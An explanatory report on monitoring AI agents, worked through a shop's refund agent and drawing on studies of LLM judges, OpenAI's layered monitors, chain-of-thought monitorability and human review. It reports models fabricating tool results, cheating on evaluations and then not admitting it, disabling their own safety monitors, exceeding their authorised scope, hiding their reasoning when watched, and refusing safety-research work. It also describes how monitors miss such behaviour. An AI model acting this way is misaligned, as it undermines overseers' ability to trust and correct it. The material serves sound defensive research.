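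Researchers at the security company dreadnode built a test using agents that look for security holes in computer systems with the owner's permission. The same scan can be legitimate on one computer and a crime on the next, depending on what the client has agreed to. The researchers designed 30 tasks in which the quickest route to the goal crossed a stated limit, and collected 100 runs by agents built on five models. Five professional penetration testers then labelled each of the 4,897 tool calls. By majority vote, 7.7% were out of scope. All five agreed on 88.1% of the calls, so even experts found some hard to classify.

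Eight language models judged the same calls with five different amounts of context, ranging from only a general policy and the proposed call to the whole trace, including the agent's reasoning. Selected results follow.

| Judge | Context beyond the general policy | Recall | Precision | Calls flagged | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | None | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | $0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | User's request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 13% | $3.22 |
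| GLM-5.2 | Whole trace | 86% | 53% | 13% | $6.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | User's request | 94% | 39% | 19% | $4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Whole trace | 84% | 46% | 14% | $17.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | User's request | 81% | 42% | 15% | $2.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole trace | 44% | 58% | 6% | $8.07 |

Seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations when given only the general policy, because it did not specify which computers were off limits. Adding the user's request raised recall to between 60% and 94%. Adding more context often made the judges perform worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, missed about a fifth of the violations with only the request and more than half with the whole trace.

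For operators who need to keep costs down, Caldwell and colleagues recommend using GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and giving it the request and earlier calls. For operators who must not miss a violation, they recommend giving Claude Opus 4.8 the request but not the earlier calls, although this setup stops nearly one call in five. No judge matched the expert testers. The best judge reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.66. The testers averaged 0.78 when the researchers compared each tester with the majority of the others.

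At these prices, the cheaper recommendation would cost the shop about $32 a day for 10,000 calls, or nearly $12,000 a year. Giving Claude Opus 4.8 the whole trace would cost about $64,000 a year. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because the refund agent makes about four calls per case, while the test runs had a median of 38.5 and so gave the judge far more to read.

A shop should apply the finding about user requests with care. A client who hires penetration testers has the authority to decide what they may access, so the judge can treat the client's request as the scope. The refund agent's requests come from customers, who have no authority to set its scope, and the forged note from a manager arrives in a customer's message. The judge should therefore receive the shop's written scope and the order record, with the customer's message labelled as a claim to check.

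Caldwell and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could persuade a judge to approve a call, but they warn that a judge that reads tool results also reads whatever an attacker has put there. If a judge has no history, an agent can keep rewording a rejected call until one version is approved. The shop's rule that a refusal ends the run would prevent this. Small differences between models mean little, because the results come from one run per configuration and two of the judges had produced some of the runs under review.

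### Comparing a monitor with chance

A monitor that often stops an agent will prevent some mistakes even if it does so at random. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, April 2026, since revised) therefore compares a monitor with random stopping. The study covers 33,583 traces from 13 models that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of the tools always return the same result for the same inputs, so Gurram could recompute what they should have returned and check each trace against it without using a language model as a judge.

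The monitor used two simple rules. It withheld the agent's answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. On 600 tasks with the model GPT-4o-mini, it withheld about a third of the answers and cut the share of tasks with a wrong answer from 55.8% to 32.8%, judged by a crude text comparison. That is only 4.3 percentage points lower than the 37.1% expected from withholding a third of the answers at random.

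Under the stricter check, this small advantage disappeared. The monitor had withheld 186 answers that Gurram could verify. Without the monitor, the agent got 100 of those tasks wrong, fewer than the roughly 130 expected in a random choice of 186 tasks. Part of the difference may be noise, because two identical runs of the same model disagreed on about 15% of tasks. Gurram withdrew the claim, made in an earlier version of the study, that the monitor reduced errors on every model that used tools.

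Most of the monitor's useful alerts came from a fault in the harness. The harness had not shown the models the tools' schemas, which list the inputs each tool accepts and their format, so the models made many malformed calls, which the rule about errors caught. When Gurram exposed the schemas, most malformed calls disappeared. The rule about errors then fired on only 2.7% of traces, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random abstention, partly because the rule about numbers flagged list numbering and parts of dates as figures the agent had made up. An operator that improves its harness should retest its monitor, because the errors the monitor used to catch may no longer occur.

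The monitor also did not help detect wrong inputs in a valid format. In another experiment, Gurram replaced one input in the agent's first tool call with a plausible wrong value, such as a different city or patient. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The rule about errors fired on 3.2% of these runs and on 3.5% of the same tasks without the change. In the shop, the agent might refund order 4417 when the customer wrote about order 4471. Both orders exist, the amount is allowed and no tool reports an error. A rule that compares the order number in the payment with the one in the customer's message would catch this mistake. Gurram suggests checks of this kind, but the study does not test them fairly.

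Language models did not do much better at noticing the damage. A panel of three estimated the effect of the wrong input at 2.5 percentage points instead of 22. The models compared the agent's answers with short descriptions of the task but did not have the correct tool results, so they could not tell a correct temperature from a wrong one.

Some agents reported results from tools they had never run. Gurram's rules detected such fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of traces, depending on the model. Gemini-2.0-Flash got 63.4% of its tasks right according to the text comparison but 5.6% according to the stricter check, largely because it seldom ran a tool. The harness was again part of the cause. When a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same response, the harness accepted the answer without running the call. Of the commercial models' 469 traces in which no tool ran, 462 followed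 this pattern. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of traces with this harness and in 93.5% with the standard interface for tool calls.

The models are old and the harness was unusual, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current agents invent results. They do show that a monitor needs to check what an agent writes against the tools' own records. If the refund agent emailed a customer to say that €38 was on its way without making the payment, a monitor that read only the email would find nothing wrong. Gurram's monitor would miss it too, because its rule about numbers needs a tool result to compare with the answer. Matching each refund email with the payment tool's record would catch the problem and take almost no time. Gurram's monitor took about seven millionths of a second per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds for the agent's own model.

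### Why most alerts are false

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Stefan Axelsson described this in 2000 for software that detects break-ins to computer systems, and the arithmetic is the same for agents. Suppose one of the refund agent's 10,000 daily calls is harmful, and the monitor has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%. It then flags an average of 0.9 harmful calls and about 100 harmless ones a day. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct, although it classifies 99% of calls correctly. For half the alerts to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000.

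A second, more thorough check can screen these alerts before a person reviews them. Suppose this check has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 2%.

| | Harmful calls | Harmless calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per day | 1 | 9,999 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the first check | 0.9 | 100 | 101 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 0.81 | 2 | 2.8 |

An employee now has about three alerts to review each day, and 29% of them are for harmful calls. But overall recall drops to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), because both checks must flag a harmful call before an employee sees it. The second check would cost less than $2 a day, since it handles only 101 calls and Claude Opus 4.8 cost 1.8 cents a call when given the whole trace.

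The calculation assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If both wrongly flag the same harmless cases, such as a generous but permitted goodwill refund, there will be far more than two false alarms a day. If they miss different harmful cases, overall recall could fall as low as 80%, even with each check's average recall unchanged. An attacker can do more damage by targeting the second check. A rule might flag the €180 refund because it exceeds the price of the kettle, but a language model might then clear the refund because of the forged note from the manager, however high the model's average recall.

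The models tested in ScopeJudge would be much less precise at the shop's base rate. GLM-5.2, given the request and earlier calls, had a precision of 50% in a test where 7.7% of the calls were violations. Its false-positive rate works out at about 7%. At that rate it would raise about 700 false alarms a day on the refund agent's calls, and only about one alert in 800 would be true. Claude Opus 4.8, in the configuration for high stakes, would raise about 1,250 false alarms a day. Caldwell and colleagues caution that precision depends on how common violations are. Their harmless calls were probably harder to judge than a shop's, since the tasks deliberately led agents close to the limits, so the shop might have a lower false-positive rate. It would have to measure the rate on its own traffic to find out.

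### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI monitors its own agents with a longer chain of checks built on the same principle. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four automated layers followed by a human response. Checks that need few resources cover a lot of activity, and more demanding ones handle what remains. All figures on the system's coverage and speed come from OpenAI.

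1. Activation probes, which are small classifiers, look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms in return.
2. A language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, tool use and chain of thought, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. An investigating agent examines what the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence.
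4. For sensitive work, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes two versions of the investigating agent. One looks for security incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent escaping its sandbox, and the other for behaviour that researchers may want to study. The most urgent alerts go to the security and training teams.

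The other layers rely on the transcript, which can be incomplete or wrong. The cross-check with network logs addresses this problem. If the transcript shows an agent only editing files while the network log shows it sending data to an unknown address, the investigator has to explain the mismatch. The shop could do the same on a small scale by comparing the refund agent's trace with the payment company's statement.

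OpenAI is still working out whether the probes detect kinds of misbehaviour it hasn't seen before. It therefore also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports. For the refund agent, the first check leaves about 9,900 calls unflagged each day, so a 5% sample sends another 495 to the second check, nearly five times as many as the alerts do. At a false-positive rate of 2%, those calls produce ten more false alarms a day, raising the employee's alerts from three to about 13. At 1.8 cents each, the extra checks cost about $9 a day.

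In return, the shop catches almost nothing extra. The first check misses one harmful call every ten days, the sample includes one in twenty of those, and the second check catches nine in ten of the ones it receives. The shop therefore catches one more harmful call about every 220 days, and overall recall rises from 81% to 81.45%. The sample is far more useful when the first check misses something common. If customers discovered a trick that got past it 200 times a day, the sample would include about ten cases on the first day. A random audit is therefore mainly useful for finding out what the first check misses, and it works best for an operator with heavy traffic, such as OpenAI.

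OpenAI sends two important kinds of activity straight to the language model reviewer, bypassing the probes: internal use of Codex and the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) of its most advanced models. The reviewer reads this activity at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

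The system extends one that OpenAI described in March 2026. The company said then that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and reviewed it within 30 minutes. Blockchain News reported that, in five months, the earlier system covered tens of millions of runs and raised no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff.

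A thousand alerts from tens of millions of runs is fewer than one per 10,000 runs. A system with very few false positives could produce a rate that low, but so could one that missed most of the harmful actions. The number of alerts doesn't show which is true, because nobody knows how many harmful actions there were. The 99.9% figure has the same limitation, since it measures only coverage. If it applied to runs, tens of thousands of them would still not be covered.

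The October system covers more than coding. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. The wider coverage responds to a gap in earlier monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that the July break-in at Hugging Face began in security evaluations where it had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors.

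OpenAI tests the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and deliberate attempts to defeat it. It has also replayed the Hugging Face incident through the new monitors, but no outside group has published a check of the result. Recall and false-positive rates for each layer would allow the kind of calculation made above for the shop. Independent measurements of those rates would be better evidence than the alert counts or the replay.

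OpenAI has reported agents weakening the monitoring around them (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026), so an agent must not be able to change its monitor. The shop can protect the monitor the same way as the trace, and set the payment tool to refuse payments when the monitor does not respond.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes monitoring as one of the company's defences, alongside sandboxes and safeguards that block actions outright. OpenAI also uses monitoring to learn how its models behave, and a late review is adequate for that purpose. *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats observation during training and deployment as one way of learning this, together with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

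Reviewing actions after they run is much less adequate for stopping a payment. Blockchain News reported that OpenAI planned in March to move towards judging high-risk actions before they run. The October reviews of coding agents still come at the end of a turn, when the agent has already acted. The refund agent pays about 50 refunds in half an hour, worth up to €10,000 at the €200 ceiling. To prevent this without delaying every call, the shop could let the agent read orders freely, have a judge approve each payment before the money leaves, and send only the emails and lookups to a slower review.

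## What monitoring shows about an agent's reasons

The shop can stop a wrong payment without knowing why the agent tried to make it, but preventing the next one usually requires knowing why. Suppose a customer complains about a broken kettle in order 4471, and the refund agent pays €38 on order 4417, which belongs to somebody else. The agent may have mixed up the two numbers. An email may have contained a planted instruction to refund 4417. An employee may have told the agent to "refund the broken kettle" when two customers had complained about kettles. Or the agent may have been pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, such as closing as many cases as possible. In all four cases, the agent makes the same tool call, which refunds €38 on order 4417 to the original card.

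| Explanation | Evidence for it | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Nothing in the emails or instructions points to order 4417 | Run the same case many times and see whether the error comes and goes | Compare order numbers before each payment |
| Planted instruction | An email or tool result tells the agent to refund 4417 | Remove that text and run the case again | Treat customers' text as claims to check |
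| Vague order | The instruction fits both orders | Add the order number and run the case again | Rewrite the instruction |
| Goal of its own | Similar wrong payments recur despite clear instructions and clean emails | Vary the cases and look for what the wrong payments have in common | Withdraw the payment tool and contact the developer |

A trace that includes the emails and instructions will often reveal a planted instruction or a vague order. It is much harder to establish that the agent had a goal of its own, because the shop first has to rule out the other explanations. A single rerun proves little, since a model doesn't always behave the same way under the same conditions, as Gurram's identical runs showed.

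The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would leave its authorised scope and attack third parties in simulated security exercises, as Financial Express reports in *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Under the original instructions, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Unclear wording therefore explains much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. Astra often acknowledged the scope in its reasoning before going beyond it. It also sometimes recognised that the exercise was a simulation, which may have affected the results.

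### Reading the reasoning before the action

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor can use this text, the chain of thought, to distinguish between explanations that fit the same tool call. If the refund agent writes "the manager's note says to refund 4417 instead", the monitor has probably found a planted instruction. If it writes "two kettle complaints are open, so I'll take the older one", the employee's order was vague. When the harness holds a payment until a monitor has read the reasoning, the shop can learn of either problem before any money is sent.

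According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), standard models cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing down intermediate steps, so a complicated plan has to appear in text that a monitor can read. The forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that this doesn't help with harm that takes little thought. Refunding the wrong order takes very little thought, for example, while an agent that spread a theft over hundreds of small refunds, each within the limits, would be more likely to need a written plan.

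In July 2025, 41 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), the first joint statement of both the promise and the limits of monitoring AI reasoning. They argued that systems which reason in human language offer a rare opportunity to look for an intention to misbehave, but warned that the method misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile. They asked developers to consider how their training and design decisions affect this opportunity.

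Crouse (2025) reported in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* that researchers had left open how much models write out their reasoning because they need to and how much because they tend to. The answer affects how long monitoring that reasoning will remain useful. A model that needs the text to complete a task would do worse without it, whereas a habit could disappear in the next round of training.

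AISI has since found many cases in which a model's written reasoning was missing or did not help. It tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated by breaking a rule or taking a shortcut that the task did not permit. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and that some wrote hardly anything about the step where it happened. When AISI asked them afterwards, less than half of their answers both named what they had done and called it wrong. AISI doesn't think they were trying to deceive anyone.

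In some of the same tests, a model reasoned about whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. A monitor therefore can't clear an action just because the reasoning contains nothing suspicious, or assume that an agent will obey a rule just because the agent mentioned the rule.

Reviewers need to be at least as cautious about explanations the agent writes for them. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports a warning from researchers at Oxford and the safety organisation SaferAI that people reviewing an agent's code tend to accept the agent's account of what it meant to do. The researchers based their analysis on public descriptions of how AI companies work and did not measure reviewers' decisions. Still, the shop's employee would be wise to read the customer's email before the agent's summary of it.

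### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Researchers call the ease of such monitoring "monitorability". *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2025, defines it as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they are or will be harmful. It depends on the monitor as well as the agent, so an agent that reasons clearly in French is unmonitorable to a monitor that can't read French. Under this definition, the reasoning of the shop's agent would only need to let a monitor predict that the refund was about to go to the wrong order. It wouldn't need to describe everything that happens inside the model.

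Testing this requires cases where the researchers already know the answer. Guan and colleagues used three kinds:

- Intervention tests change one part of the prompt and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to find that influence in the agent's output. In one test, the researchers added a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case.
- Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. In a physics question about the speed of a muon, a correct answer almost certainly relied on one of three routes through relativity theory, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning.
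- Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals what the agent did. If a programming task is impossible and all its automatic checks pass, the agent must have tampered with something.

Intervention tests, like the reruns the shop might try, can understate how often something influenced a model's choice. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options and a hint that the answer is D. Without the hint, a model that guesses picks D 25% of the time. With it, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D 85% of the time (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25). Researchers who observe only the 25% and the 85% can conclude that the hint caused at least 60 of every 85 choices of D, or 71%, provided it doesn't put the model off D. The true share is 80 in 85, or 94%. A monitor gets a full recall score if it attributes at least 71% of those choices to the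 hint.

Suppose the shop runs the kettle case 100 times with a suspicious sentence in the customer's email and 100 times without it. The agent refunds order 4417 in 45 of the runs with the sentence and 5 of the runs without it. By the same reasoning, the sentence caused at least 40 of the 45 wrong refunds. The shop still can't tell which ones, or whether the sentence caused the original payment.

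The score that Guan and colleagues use, called g-mean², multiplies recall by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate)

A perfect monitor scores 1, one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. For intervention tests, the researchers use the adjusted recall and take the geometric mean of the second factor across the runs with and without the change. They rejected F1 because it depends on how common the behaviour is, so a model that misbehaved less often could seem harder to monitor even if the monitor were equally accurate.

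That choice suits comparisons between models, but the score doesn't measure an operator's workload. Almost all of the shop's alerts were false at 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, even though a monitor with those rates gets a high score of 0.89.

### What monitors gain from the reasoning

Guan and colleagues gave their monitor, usually GPT-5 Thinking, different parts of the agents' output. The monitor did rather poorly when it saw only tool calls, their results and final answers, and much better when it saw only the reasoning. It generally did best when it saw everything. The researchers concluded that most of the models they tested were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable.

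The clearest exception came when agents could not finish a task because tools failed or information was missing. Some agents claimed to have finished anyway, and the monitor missed some of these false claims. An agent can make such a claim without planning it, so its reasoning may not mention it. The monitor therefore still has to check the agent's messages against the tools' records.

Longer reasoning generally made agents easier to monitor. Many models let an operator choose how much they reason, so the shop could pay for more reasoning before each refund. It could also switch to a smaller model and let it reason for longer. In OpenAI's tests, this often made the agent much easier to monitor, with a small loss of ability. It takes more computing overall, which Guan and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

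Follow-up questions also helped the monitor, though OpenAI's researchers describe this finding as preliminary. They asked the agent about its work and gave the monitor the reasoning the agent wrote while answering. This is consistent with AISI's finding that models seldom admitted to cheating, because AISI reported how often models confessed, while OpenAI's monitor could also read the reasoning behind the answers.

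All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's agents look easier to monitor than other companies' agents. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so other groups can now try different monitors. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposes using measurements like these to decide how much monitoring an agent needs, and what kind.

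An operator may not have access to a model's full reasoning. Guan and colleagues left Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 series and Anthropic's Claude 4 series out of their study because outside users could see only summaries of the models' reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum gives a safety reason for keeping the full text private. If developers expected the public to read it, they might train models to make it look respectable, and it would then reveal less. But a shop that rents such a model has to rely on the developer to read the reasoning, and the developer doesn't know which order the customer meant.

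### The decline reported for GPT-6 Astra

By March 2026, OpenAI had begun to measure "controllability", a model's ability to alter its chain of thought when instructed to. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported a success rate of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking on reasoning of 10,000 characters. OpenAI called the low scores good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it.

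In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. According to Financial Express, Astra complied with instructions about its chain of thought 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the March figure, which came from longer reasoning, because shorter reasoning is easier to control. The newspaper also reports that Astra sometimes changed or reduced its visible reasoning when it had information that a monitor was reading it.

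A monitor can still see the agent's actions. The refund agent can't pay a refund without calling the payment tool, however little it writes. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's published safety report for the model, notes that monitors that see only actions reportedly work better on Astra than on earlier models. OpenAI's monitor reads both the model's actions and what it writes. The commentary also points out that actions are much less informative about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model couldn't solve the problem or held back.

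The decline also makes some of OpenAI's encouraging results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may well have behaved better, but the number of correct flags would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor's recall fell from 90% to 45%. A monitor that also reads actions probably lost much less recall than that, but the flag count alone isn't enough to tell whether behaviour improved.

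The cause of the decline is disputed. OpenAI attributes it to Astra's greater intelligence and says that neither architectural changes nor direct training of the reasoning text caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline, but argues that the drop is too large for that to be the only cause. One suspected cause is an architectural change that lets the model compute for longer before it writes each token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had raised concerns that models were becoming less legible. OpenAI denies dismissing them for this reason. Korbak, one of the three, had publicly attributed Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence.

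OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, gives more detailed evidence. It examines two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model works without written reasoning and how well it can control that reasoning. Models that predicted text better after initial training worked better without written reasoning, as did models with some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The reinforcement learning result is surprising because, in the March study, one form of it had reduced control by more than a factor of ten.

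OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but it calls both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. A model's control over its reasoning text is a reason to rely on that text less, but it is far from proof that the model is deceiving anyone.

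### Which evidence may disappear

AISI had predicted much of this in May. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profit groups, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. They consider chain of thought the most informative evidence monitors have today, but think it is under significant pressure. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, but a €38 refund on the wrong order is not obviously incriminating.

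Other evidence is also at risk. Current agents usually store their memories and exchange messages as text, but future ones may use lists of numbers that people can't read. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, and Taylor and colleagues say this already threatens the validity of some safety audits.

When the AISI team calls one of the twenty listed dangers "likely", it means a 55–75% chance that the danger will reach the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. These figures are expert judgements rather than measured frequencies. Taylor and colleagues consider each prediction uncertain but think oversight as a whole is likely to weaken unless developers intervene.

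The experts disagree about whether developers will move to models that reason mainly in internal numbers, which would remove most of the readable text, and about how far models will develop concepts that people don't share. Some doubt that honeypots, which are tests that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, produce meaningful results. The experts also disagree about whether a model trained to report its own misbehaviour will keep doing so in ordinary use.

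Seven months later, AISI reported its own measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. From tests of unreleased models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI had little time to test Astra itself and could not complete the tests that would have shown how well the model evades monitors while working as an agent.

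UK AISI published its introduction to the subject, *Technical primer* (2026), on the same day, 2 December. It defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Monitors need to detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and strategies that nobody approved. The wrong refund could be any of these. "Intended" refers to what people want from the system, so a monitor can meet this definition without establishing what, if anything, the system wants.

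### What activation probes add

If agents write down less of their reasoning, monitors could use activation probes like those in OpenAI's first screen, which use the model's internal activations and can raise an alert even when the agent writes no reasoning. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alert if the total is above a threshold. Developers set the weights by fitting the probe to labelled examples.

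A probe can only find patterns that match its examples. If a developer fits one to runs in which agents paid the wrong person, it may learn a pattern that tends to precede wrong payments, whether the cause was a misread number or a planted instruction. The shop could hold the payment when alerted, but it wouldn't know what had gone wrong. A probe fitted to examples of fraud might respond to the topic itself and raise an alert when an honest customer reports a stolen card. The developer can test for this with harmless cases on the same subject, but the score still only measures similarity to past examples.

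Taylor and colleagues see methods that examine a model's internals as a promising backstop. Simple probes are starting to appear in commercial systems. More advanced methods are still experimental, and the AISI team doesn't think they can yet replace the evidence that may disappear.

### Whether monitoring reveals what an agent "wants"

*Astra is hard to monitor* infers a consciousness of guilt from tests in which the model's reasoning changed most when it was attempting something harmful and knew about the monitor. The tests support a narrower claim, that the model's output differed between harmful and harmless tasks when a monitor was present. They don't show whether the cause was a guilty motive or a pattern learned from training text. The model could have learned such a pattern because, as the commentary notes, that text may include many descriptions of AI companies reading models' reasoning.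 Whether an agent could have motives in a fuller sense is a philosophical question that monitoring can't settle.

In the case of the wrong refund, the payment company's records establish that the shop's agent refunded order 4417. The reasoning text and the reruns can support a claim about why it did so, such as "it followed the note in the email". None of this evidence establishes that the agent has a lasting tendency to make such payments across many situations. Even a sentence like "I'll pay this one to close the case" comes from a single run and may not reappear in the next.

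Assessing an agent's dispositions requires many runs under varied conditions. In its cheating tests, for example, AISI found the same kind of behaviour in all five models over hundreds of runs. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers trained them.

A result that shows no misbehavior is harder to interpret. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as programming assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to engage with some of the work. A refusal has several possible explanations too, including excessive caution and a real objection to the research.

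The shop could test its agent on 300 varied cases. If the agent made no wrong payments, the shop could be about 95% confident that the true rate of wrong payments was below 1%. This limit comes from a rule of thumb that divides three by the number of clean trials. At 2,500 cases a day, a rate just below 1% would mean almost 25 wrong payments. The estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones and that the agent behaves the same way in both. The shop would need to repeat the tests whenever the developer updated the model.

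## Human approval and review

Software can check every call the refund agent makes, but the shop may still want an employee to decide some cases. The shop then has to choose when the employee sees a case and how many they see. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with software agents, divides their oversight into setting limits beforehand, planning a task with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The shop's written scope already sets the limits. The table compares four ways to involve a person after that.

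| Arrangement | Best use | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | A few actions that are costly and hard to undo, or a new agent's first days | The employee approves planted errors and spends less and less time on each decision |
| Approve only listed actions | Routine work with a few known dangers | Harm comes from actions that nobody listed, or staff keep adding exceptions |
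| Watch and interrupt | Long, mostly reversible tasks, watched by someone who knows the work | Interruptions come after the damage, or never |
| Review samples afterwards | Frequent, cheap and reversible actions | Customers complain about errors that the samples missed |

When an employee must approve every action, it is hard to tell from the records when review is failing, because every call that runs has a human approval whether or not anyone read it. A high approval rate proves little, since if one of the agent's 10,000 daily calls is harmful, even a perfect reviewer approves 99.99% of them. The shop learns more by occasionally planting a wrong refund and checking whether the employee catches it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions that researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking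 summaries.

With a list, the agent could read orders freely but would need approval for any refund above €100. Amazon's Bedrock Agents lets a person either confirm a proposed action or take over and change its details, so an employee could correct the €180 refund to €38 instead of rejecting it. A €38 refund on the wrong order would still go through without approval because it is below the limit. Users can also weaken a list over time by adding exceptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of those rules let the agent run any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing every command.

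Watching an agent as it works suits programming better than refunds. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but the refund agent paid the customer seven seconds after opening order 4471, leaving little time to step in. The person also has to keep watching. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed a graduate student who scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

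Reviewing a sample of cases mostly finds common errors, as with OpenAI's random checks. Suppose an employee reads 50 of the day's 2,500 cases. If the agent mishandles one case in 50, the sample will include at least one mishandled case on about 64% of days. If it mishandles one in 2,500, the employee will see a mishandled case about once every 50 days.

An operator can combine these arrangements. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the effect of an action. Logs and a later check may be enough for low-risk browsing, while high-impact actions generally need a preview or approval. It also recommends that agents prefer reversible steps, such as drafting an email before sending it. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants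 strongly preferred it. Those results concern speed and preference, so they don't show that the extra checks catch more harmful actions.

### How many people the shop would need

| What employees review | Number a day | Time for each | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 10,000 | 30 seconds | 83 |
| Every payment | 2,500 | 30 seconds | 21 |
| Alerts from the first automatic check | 101 | 5 minutes | 8.4 |
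| Alerts left after the second check | 2.8 | 5 minutes | 0.2 |
| A random sample of cases | 50 | 5 minutes | 4.2 |

If an employee can spend six hours of a shift on review, approving every call takes 14 people a day, or about 20 on the payroll to cover a seven-day week. They would cost far more than the agent. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70–75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and computing for the model another 20–25%. The finding covers only one use, but it is consistent with the shop's estimate.

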